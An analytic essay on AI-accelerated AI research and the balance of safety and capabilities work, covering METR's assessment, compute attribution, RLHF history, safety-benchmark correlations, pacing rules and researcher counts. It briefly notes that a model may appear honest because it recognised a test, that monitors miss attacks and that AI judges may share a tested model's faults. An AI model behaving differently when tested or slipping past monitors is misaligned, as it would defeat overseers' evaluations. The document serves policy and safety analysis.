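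Unreleased models matter to this result because they rule out the reading that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, according to the assessment, which Chan and Huamani (2026) quote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They also report METR's caveat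 that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, and it adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also did not ask to try the unreleased models. Outsiders can examine the benchmark index, which by itself is compatible with a small or large acceleration, but they must rely on METR's account for most of the rest.

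In its published risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI increased research speed by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

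If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Algorithms supply only part of progress, so they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times allowing for other causes. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, sustaining it may by now require a labour speed-up of about 10 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

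Direct estimates of the effect on researchers vary widely:

- Greenblatt's guess for the first version of Mythos was about 1.55 times.
- Kwa's central estimate in July was about 2.5 times. It rests on the eightfold rise in code, which could overstate the gain if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose or programs that nobody much needs.
- In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work, but 3 times in its speed.
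- Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times from internal models in the autumn, a figure that Cotra thinks fits her own estimate surprisingly well.

Self-reports deserve suspicion. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR has since piloted a better method in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants either the newer Claude model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result compares two models on one task with a numerical score, so it can't be used to estimate how much either model helps with research as a whole.

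### How much of the acceleration is due to compute

Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a lab can also give its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to do so. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each chip-hour of experiments becomes more valuable. In Greenblatt's formula, if the price of compute stays constant, a lab that gets four times the labour should also buy four times the research compute.

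Labour then contributes a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14, and compute a factor of 4^0.45, or 1.87, which multiply to 4. On a log scale, 55 percent of the speed-up comes from AI labour and 45 percent from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent for other causes.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. A lab that wants more research compute has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. But Tadepalli calculates that the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI labour to get 80 percent of the joint credit. In that case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the adjustment implied by a constant price. Remarks by the staff METR interviewed support Tadepalli's view, as one staff member described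 ideas and compute as the only remaining bottlenecks.

There is still no figure for Anthropic's research compute over time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes the compute used to serve customers. Compute was also growing fast during the slower period that METR used for comparison, and Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than it did then.

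Both sides can be right, in a sense, if the extra chips were worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. In that case AI also caused the purchase, and Tadepalli suspects that METR counted it that way. With research compute held constant, four times the labour yields 2.14 times the software progress instead of 4 times. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favours regulation that limits research compute as a way to slow capabilities research.

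The division of compute also affects the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. Suppose AI makes both safety and capabilities researchers four times faster, and progress on both sides follows Greenblatt's formula. If the lab then quadruples the compute for capabilities research and leaves the compute for safety research unchanged, capabilities research will progress at 4 times its old rate and safety research at 2.14 times. The ratio falls by 46 percent.

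### AI agents in safety research

METR measured capabilities, so its assessment does not show whether Anthropic's safety research also sped up. One direct test of AI labour on safety is the $18,000 experiment of April 2026. It studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. Anthropic reports that agents running on Claude closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing findings with one another.

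The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people do in a week, so the comparison does not show that they were better per hour. They were cheap, at about $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which may be the harder part of safety research.

AI does best where a program can check the answer. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its best model averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Progress on research judgement is slower. Anthropic picked 129 moments because its researchers had chosen a bad next step, and asked models to suggest their own. Another model judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

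Capabilities research has many checkable results, such as running time, benchmark scores and the cost of a training run. Safety research has fewer, though a team can hide a flaw in a model and see whether agents find it, or count the attacks that a monitoring program misses. A low rate of deception in a test may mean that the model is honest or that it recognised the test, and counting deceptive answers doesn't distinguish these cases. Using AI to judge the results doesn't remove the problem, because the judge may have the same fault as the model being tested.

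Suppose, as an illustration, that AI makes checkable work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up other work, and that checkable tasks fill 70 percent of capabilities researchers' time and 40 percent of safety researchers' time. Under the method Kwa uses for programming, labour becomes about 5 times (10^0.7) as productive in capabilities research and about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as productive in safety research. If compute is unchanged and Greenblatt's exponents apply to both, the rate of safety progress relative to capabilities progress falls by about a third.

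Automation probably favours capabilities at present, though nobody has measured by how much, and the advantage may not last. The models' suggestions in Anthropic's test of research judgement were improving too. Safety researchers can also turn more of their problems into ones with checkable answers, as the April experiment did, but they risk solving a better-defined problem instead of the one they have.

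A capabilities researcher may need months to become useful in safety, but a lab can move AI agents from capabilities to safety research in an afternoon. Those agents run on chips, so the amount of AI labour safety research gets increasingly depends on how much compute labs give it.

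## Work that advances both safety and capabilities

A lab that moves compute from capabilities to safety may still use some of it to make its models more capable, because many projects advance both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it less likely to do things its users don't want, and also makes it a better product. Progress on one side from work aimed at the other is called spillover.

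Capabilities work helps safety partly because better models are better research assistants. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI to speed up safety research as the labs' main alignment strategy. If that strategy works, slowing capabilities also slows safety somewhat. In the threshold race, where safety gains 5 units a year and capabilities 100, suppose that 2 of the 5 units are a by-product of capabilities work. Halving the capabilities rate then lowers the safety rate to 4. Safety reaches 80 units at the threshold, less than the 100 it would reach if its rate stayed at 5 but well above the 50 it reaches with no slowdown.

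Spillover in the other direction can happen through conversation alone. Some people worried about AI discuss capabilities in public because they assume that specialists have already thought of anything they could say. Cameron D. (2026) disputes this in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, arguing that some questions have so many parts, and so many plausible approaches, that experts can't have covered them all, and an outsider may add something new.

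### When a mixed project improves the ratio

Suppose a project adds a to the safety rate r_S and d to the capabilities rate r_C. It improves the ratio of rates if

(r_S + a) / (r_C + d) > r_S / r_C

Multiplying out and removing r_S × r_C from both sides leaves a × r_C > d × r_S. When d is above zero, this is the same as

a / d > r_S / r_C

The project must therefore raise the safety rate by a larger percentage than it raises the capabilities rate. The table applies this condition to the threshold race, in which AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 units of capability.

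| Added to safety and capabilities | Ratio of rates | Years to the threshold | Safety at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.050 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.055 | 9.1 | 54.5 |
| 1 and 30 | 0.046 | 7.7 | 46.2 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.055 | 10.0 | 55.0 |

If safety work would otherwise produce 5 units of progress and capabilities work 100, a project that adds 1 unit to safety and 10 to capabilities speeds up safety by 20 percent and capabilities by 10 percent, so it improves the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. If the project added 30 units to capabilities instead of 10, it would worsen the ratio. At 20 units, the ratio would stay the same.

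Even the better of these two projects brings dangerous capabilities forward by about eleven months. The ratio already accounts for the safety research people would have done in that time, but not for the laws or international agreements they might have made. Someone who values those highly could reject the project even though it improves the ratio. A pure safety project would do just as well with less than half the safety gain, so a team that can choose between the two should hold the mixed project to a higher standard than passing the test.

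Mixed projects also can't raise the overall ratio above their own a/d. If every new project adds 1 to safety and 15 to capabilities, the overall ratio rises toward 0.067 but never reaches the 0.1 that people need in the threshold race. The test also gets easier to pass as the overall ratio worsens. At a ratio of 0.02, the project that adds 1 to safety and 30 to capabilities would pass.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, states a stricter rule in *Research Projects*. It does not pursue research that makes models safer by improving their general capabilities, however large the safety gain.

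Both a and d should include only progress that would not have happened without the project. If rivals would have made 20 of the 30 units of capability progress that year, d is 10 and the project helps. Much of the argument over the best-known mixed project is about this adjustment.

### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The lab then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to improve AI safety, and the company later used it in its products. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he concluded that this work had not done more harm than good.

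He argued for the method because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it toward the ones they like. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since some bad actions look fine. But he thought it hard to work productively on the harder problems before anyone had put the basic solution into practice. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on the same components.

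Critics in the safety community objected that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano answered that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF themselves once it mattered to their revenue. He also argued that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress afterwards. He later added a "wild" guess that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. If that guess is right, his work improved the ratio of safety to capabilities progress if it sped up safety research by more than a few tenths of a percent, which is a small amount for someone who helped develop one of the field's main methods.

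One commenter, writing just after ChatGPT came out, thought that RLHF was already very important commercially because it was almost the only thing that set ChatGPT apart from GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter also did not think RLHF was inevitable. About two and a half years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and by the commenter's account the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

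Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to an accessible chat interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He and a commenter disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The commenter was counting all AI investment, guessed at $200 to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had increased that by 2 to 5 percent. He estimated that advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The commenter still thought that the added investment would do three to five times as much to hasten dangerous AI as other AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

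There was little evidence of how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the successor was modestly better. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also have had different training data.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, then became notorious for its aggressive behaviour. The commenter who had valued ChatGPT at $10 billion called Sydney "economically unviable" and took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF. That claim relied on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. If the guess was right, Sydney is evidence for both sides, since RLHF would have made it better behaved and more marketable.

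Another objection was that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. He replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. In the threshold race, losing one to four weeks of safety progress reduces safety by 0.1 to 0.4 units out of 50, and losing 20 weeks, five times the upper figure, reduces it by 1.9. RLHF improved the ratio if it added more to safety than this loss by the time of the threshold.

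Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of the safety gain, which by this reckoning matters more than whether the acceleration was one week or ten. One critic thought progress on capabilities is far easier to make than progress on alignment, especially for people who aren't working on alignment's core problems. The possible effect on the race between companies is also hard to express in weeks. Christiano himself didn't think improving RLHF automatically counts as alignment research, and wanted each project to include an argument that it addresses an important failure.

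### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers often measure a project's effect on safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how much scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

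"Safetywashing" collected the scores of 26 chat models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to the largest open models of early 2024, on twelve capabilities benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score. The paper then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

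| What a high score indicates | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Conversation that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
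| Refusing harmful requests despite human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. Capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the first four tests in the table measured capability about as well as tests designed for the purpose. Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability.

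How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend entirely on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70 percent of the time when it gives its answer a 70 percent chance. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when the model gets more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5 percent. Root mean squared calibration error leaves accuracy out, and its correlation was 20.1 percent.

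A lab that uses a benchmark like TruthfulQA to estimate a, the safety gain, will therefore count some of its capabilities progress twice, once as d and once as a. That can make almost any project appear to improve the ratio. Researchers can avoid the error by testing the same model before and after applying a safety method, but Ren and colleagues doubted that such a practice would last. They pointed to BBQ, a bias test in which some questions have a clear answer in the text. Its creators included these questions only for comparison, and scores on them had a 77 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind cited those scores as a safety result.

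A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. The correlation may reflect a real spillover from capabilities to safety, in which case the property will probably improve without help and safety researchers can work on something else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because a badly designed test might measure nothing of interest. They also left out areas that had no established benchmarks, including the study of models' internal workings and the detection of hidden backdoors.

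The percentages come from models far weaker than today's, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a language test made of questions that the best models of its time had answered incorrectly, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent. The recommendation to publish a capabilities correlation with every new safety benchmark is now more useful than the percentages themselves.

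### Deciding what counts as capabilities work

If regulators could measure a and d for every project, they could allow the ones that improve the ratio. They can't, so proposals to limit capabilities research rely on simpler tests. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that restrict how much compute companies spend on improving capabilities. They set it three aims:

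- Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities should slow AI progress substantially.
- This should remain true when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated rule because it lets companies put their remaining compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and they would consider dropping either one if it made the rule too hard to apply.

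In doubtful cases, they would rather count safety work as capabilities work than the reverse. Suppose a lab may spend 20 percent of its compute on capabilities and spends another 10 percent on safety. If it labels capabilities work using 5 percent of its compute as safety research, it really spends 25 percent on capabilities and only 5 percent on safety. If an auditor instead counts safety work using 5 percent as capabilities, the lab must cut either some capabilities research or the safety work itself to stay under the limit. Either way, capabilities advance no faster than the limit allows. Companies also have a strong incentive to deliberately mislabel capabilities work as safety research.

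This preference has a downside for safety. A mixed project that counts as capabilities work must compete for the limited allowance with projects that only improve the product, and a lab under commercial pressure may well choose the product projects. Some of the mixed projects that lose out would have improved the ratio.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, draw a similar line for the audited compute disclosures they want labs to publish. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also benefits safety. Their test is in effect whether d is above zero, so the project that adds 1 and 10 counts as capabilities compute. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, and would accept one that prevents labs from making large capabilities gains with compute labelled as something else.

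Three real kinds of project show how these principles work in practice.

RLHF on a lab's next flagship model would almost certainly count as capabilities work, even if the lab's motive is safety, because it uses a good deal of compute and improves the product. Dean and Larsen explicitly list generating training data and training more capable models as capabilities work.

**Protecting a model against misuse** is easier to exclude from capabilities research. Anthropic has a system called Anvil, in which Claude searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. Dean and Larsen put programs that check for misuse in a separate category from capabilities research, and such work seems to fit Westover and Sheffield's narrow safety activities. If the lab also used the results to train a generally stronger model, that compute would count toward capabilities.

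**Small experiments in automated safety research** add little to total compute. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) used a small open model after someone had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They gave an OpenAI agent twelve hours and a server with one graphics chip to restore safe behaviour while keeping the model useful. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, so it makes no practical difference whether this work is labelled safety or capabilities. The label would matter if a lab ran the same process on thousands of chips, because an agent that learns to improve one model's refusals may also learn to improve models in general. In that case, Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting would favour labelling the work as capabilities.

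*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and, with limited exceptions, to publish all the code and results. A lab that used this compute for capabilities would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The paper suggests starting at around 5 percent of compute, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the share to perhaps 25 percent if the rule works.

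The projections assume that spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capabilities directly. Only 5 percent is officially assigned to capabilities, so this spillover doubles the effective share to 10 percent, which affects how much a lab gains from giving safety a larger share. There is no measurement to check this assumption against.

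Publication could also make the safety research worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that labs might keep their newest code and methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the results less relevant to their newest models. In *Labs' unpublishable alignment science* (2026), Daniel Tan suspected that labs already have alignment findings they can never release, because the findings are too close to commercial secrets about how they train their models. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold such details case by case, but would instruct the auditors to make sure that any capabilities progress is still published. For the kind of findings Tan describes, the auditors would still have to separate safety from capabilities.

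## How many researchers work on each

Safety work is hard to tell from capabilities work, which also makes it hard to count the people who do each. The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists organisations working on AI safety and estimates the staff of each. It gives totals of about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE.

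The same author's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the numbers at 300 and 100, and projected that technical researchers could reach 1,000 by the end of the decade. The curve the author fitted in 2025 shows that technical staff have grown by 21 percent a year. At that rate, they would reach 1,000 in 2028.

### How good the safety count is

The author made what they called an intuitive guess of each organisation's FTEs after checking its team page, LinkedIn and published work. The corrected technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. Three of these organisations, with 25 FTEs between them, closed in 2024, leaving 604. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest entry, with 50. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, which together make up about 15 percent of the technical total.

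The lab figures are probably too low. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The author tried to include only teams working full-time on safety, and inferred the figures partly from research agendas and publications, which leave out people whose work the labs do not publish.

The list has other errors, both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed with 10 FTEs, estimated that about 18 technical people there worked on safety, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing from the list. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 non-technical FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of advanced AI. The 2022 baseline for non-technical work is just as uncertain.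 A commenter on the 2022 post went through the organisations again and got about 55 people instead of 93.

Another commenter noticed that the 2025 post had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current figure might also be 50 to 100 percent too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the revision came from a change in method. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the 2025 post used each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. The author accepted that the resulting total of about 50 for 2015 was too high.

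Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was. The two headline estimates, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26 percent a year instead of 21. Some of the increase between those estimates may only reflect a more thorough search, so neither rate is clearly more accurate.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026. Growth of 21 percent would bring the technical total to about 730. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) described the labs as looking to strengthen their safety teams. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, but these include policy and security jobs as well as safety ones, and the number of vacancies does not show how large the teams are.

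### Whom to count on the capabilities side

No comparable list of capabilities researchers exists, so people use whatever counts of lab employees or machine learning papers they can find. Even one company's headcount can be uncertain. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, which relies heavily on market research firms, puts OpenAI at about 7,400 employees in 2025, while a passage quoted in a comment on the 2025 safety count gives about 3,000. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with later reports. In March 2026 OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 employees by the end of the year, which Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) described as nearly doubling. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* puts the starting point at roughly 4,500.

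OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 12,000 employees in 2025. OpenAI had 3,000, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives 2,300 for Anthropic and 6,700 for Google DeepMind. These counts are not quite comparable. According to *AI companies*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside Google DeepMind.

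Most lab employees are not researchers. According to Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Epoch AI, 2026), research accounted for 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI in early March. Jobs selling the products or helping customers use them accounted for 31 percent at Anthropic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 18 percent. Researchers probably make up a larger share of existing staff than of vacancies, because the surge in sales hiring is recent.

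The boundary of capabilities work is also unclear. OpenAI had 21 openings related to designing its own chips. These made up 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings altogether and about 50 in research. The chip designers do no AI research, but they add to the compute that researchers can use.

The table shows how much the choice of denominator matters. For illustration, it assumes that a fifth of lab employees do research and that 100,000 people worldwide write machine learning papers. The last column uses the 85 safety FTEs that the 2025 count attributes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

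| People counted | Number | Per technical safety FTE worldwide | Per safety FTE in the three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff of the three labs | 2,400 | 4 | 28 |
| All employees of the three labs | 12,000 | 20 | 141 |
| All authors of machine learning papers | 100,000 | 166 | not comparable |

Estimates range from one safety researcher for every four researchers at the leading labs to one for every 166 AI researchers, so people can choose a figure that makes safety research look well staffed or neglected. The first figure compares safety staff everywhere, including universities and governments, with researchers at only three companies. The second counts authors whose work has little to do with frontier models, such as people who train programs to read medical scans, and it includes safety researchers in both groups being compared.

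The figure of 28 is the most like-for-like comparison because it counts only researchers at the same companies. If the labs' safety teams were twice as large as listed, it would fall to 14.

### Whether the ratio is falling

A commenter on the 2025 count thought that the number of capabilities researchers was growing faster than the number of safety researchers, at perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year. According to the passage cited as evidence, OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had also more than tripled in size, and the number of machine learning papers per year had roughly doubled every two years.

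Doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year, and tripling over four years is 32 percent a year, so the commenter's range fits the papers and the slower labs. OpenAI's tenfold growth is much faster, at 78 percent a year.

Lab headcounts have grown even faster since then. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 in late 2023. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026, so its staff slightly more than doubled each year on average.

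Anthropic's current headcount has to be estimated from its finances. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Axios, 2026) puts revenue over the past twelve months at $6.6 million per employee. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Adding an allowance for the last quarter of 2025 and dividing by revenue per employee gives roughly 5,000 to 5,700 employees, which would mean that its staff has nearly tripled each year.

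These totals overstate the growth in researchers, because so much of the hiring is for sales. If a lab doubles its staff while the share who are researchers falls from 30 to 20 percent, it has only a third more researchers. The commenter's 30 to 40 percent could therefore be about right for researchers even though total staff grow much faster, but nobody outside the labs has the figures to check this.

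Counting papers doesn't settle the matter either. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) studied progress in AI over a long period and found that patents and publications doubled only every ten years, growing about 7 percent a year. This long-run average may be a poor guide to the recent boom, but it shows that the answer depends on which papers and years one counts.

If capabilities staff grow at a yearly rate g_C and safety staff at g_S, the time in which the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers halves is

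halving time = ln 2 / [ln(1 + g_C) − ln(1 + g_S)]

If the result is negative, the ratio is rising, and the size of the number is the time it takes to double. The table shows the results for both estimates of safety growth.

| Growth on the capabilities side | Safety growing 21% a year | Safety growing 26% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (patents and publications, long run) | doubles in 5.7 years | doubles in 4.3 years |
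| 30% (commenter's low figure) | halves in 9.7 years | halves in 22 years |
| 40% (commenter's high figure) | halves in 4.8 years | halves in 6.6 years |
| 100% (all staff at a fast-growing lab) | halves in 1.4 years | halves in 1.5 years |

The commenter's figures and the fitted 21 percent annual growth in safety imply that the ratio halves in roughly five to ten years. If safety grew five percentage points faster, the upper end would rise to 22 years, and the safety count is too rough to rule that out. The ratio is probably falling, since most recent measures of capabilities growth exceed 26 percent a year, but its rate of decline is unclear.

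If progress on both sides rose with the square root of effort, as in the earlier example, halving the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, with compute changing in proportion, would reduce safety progress relative to capabilities progress by 29 percent rather than by half.

### What headcounts miss

An FTE count gives a recent graduate the same weight as the specialist in biological and chemical risks whom OpenAI was seeking in July, according to Axios, at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Weighting researchers by pay would be a crude correction. It would raise the labs' share of the safety field, but also the capabilities total, since the labs pay their other researchers well too.

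It is hard to say whether 600 people is a small number, because individuals differ greatly in what they achieve. In the discussion of the 2025 count, one commenter compared the field with the 690,900 people in "green jobs" in the UK, and another objected that those are not research jobs. The author preferred comparisons with projects that had a definite technical aim, such as the Human Genome Project, with roughly 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with roughly 2,000. The author thought these figures suggested that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. But the author also listed the Apollo program, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which involved one, and nobody knows which of these AI safety most resembles. A commenter replied that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than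 having too many.

Many people without a safety job title also work on safety. An engineer on a product team may build a system for detecting misuse, and a university researcher may publish on model robustness without calling it AI safety. If 1,000 lab engineers each spent a tenth of their time on such work, they would add 100 FTEs, more than the 2025 total for the three labs combined. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the labs and in academia. This estimate covers a broader group than the 1,100 in the 2025 count and includes people who spend only part of their time on these risks.

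Counting papers instead of people would avoid relying on job titles, but someone would still have to decide which papers concern safety. A search for "safety" finds papers on self-driving cars and misses studies of a model's internal activity that never use the word. Researchers' own labels can also mislead. In the 2025 count, more than 300 people had the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, compared with 45 in 2022, but some of them may have adopted the label for work they were already doing.

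Headcounts are becoming less informative every month because they don't include the growing use of AI agents. According to *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's overview of the industry, Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. This is an imperfect measure of work done, since researchers may use agents on tasks that were not worth doing before.

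Leaving agents out of the count distorts the ratio if one side uses them more than the other. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of 0.10. If agents add the work of one person per safety researcher and four people per capabilities researcher, the lab has the equivalent of 200 people on safety and 5,000 on capabilities. The ratio of labour is then 0.04, although the ratio of researchers is still 0.10.

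## How labs divide their compute

AI agents run on chips, so a lab's compute reflects work that a headcount misses. Outsiders know most about how labs split compute between research and serving customers, and much less about how much of the research concerns safety. Research here includes the final training of new models and the experiments that come before it.

### Research and serving customers

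OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference for its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which bases this on reported figures. In 2024 a larger share went to research. Most of that research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. Safety teams also run experiments, so much of a lab's research compute could in principle move from capabilities to safety.

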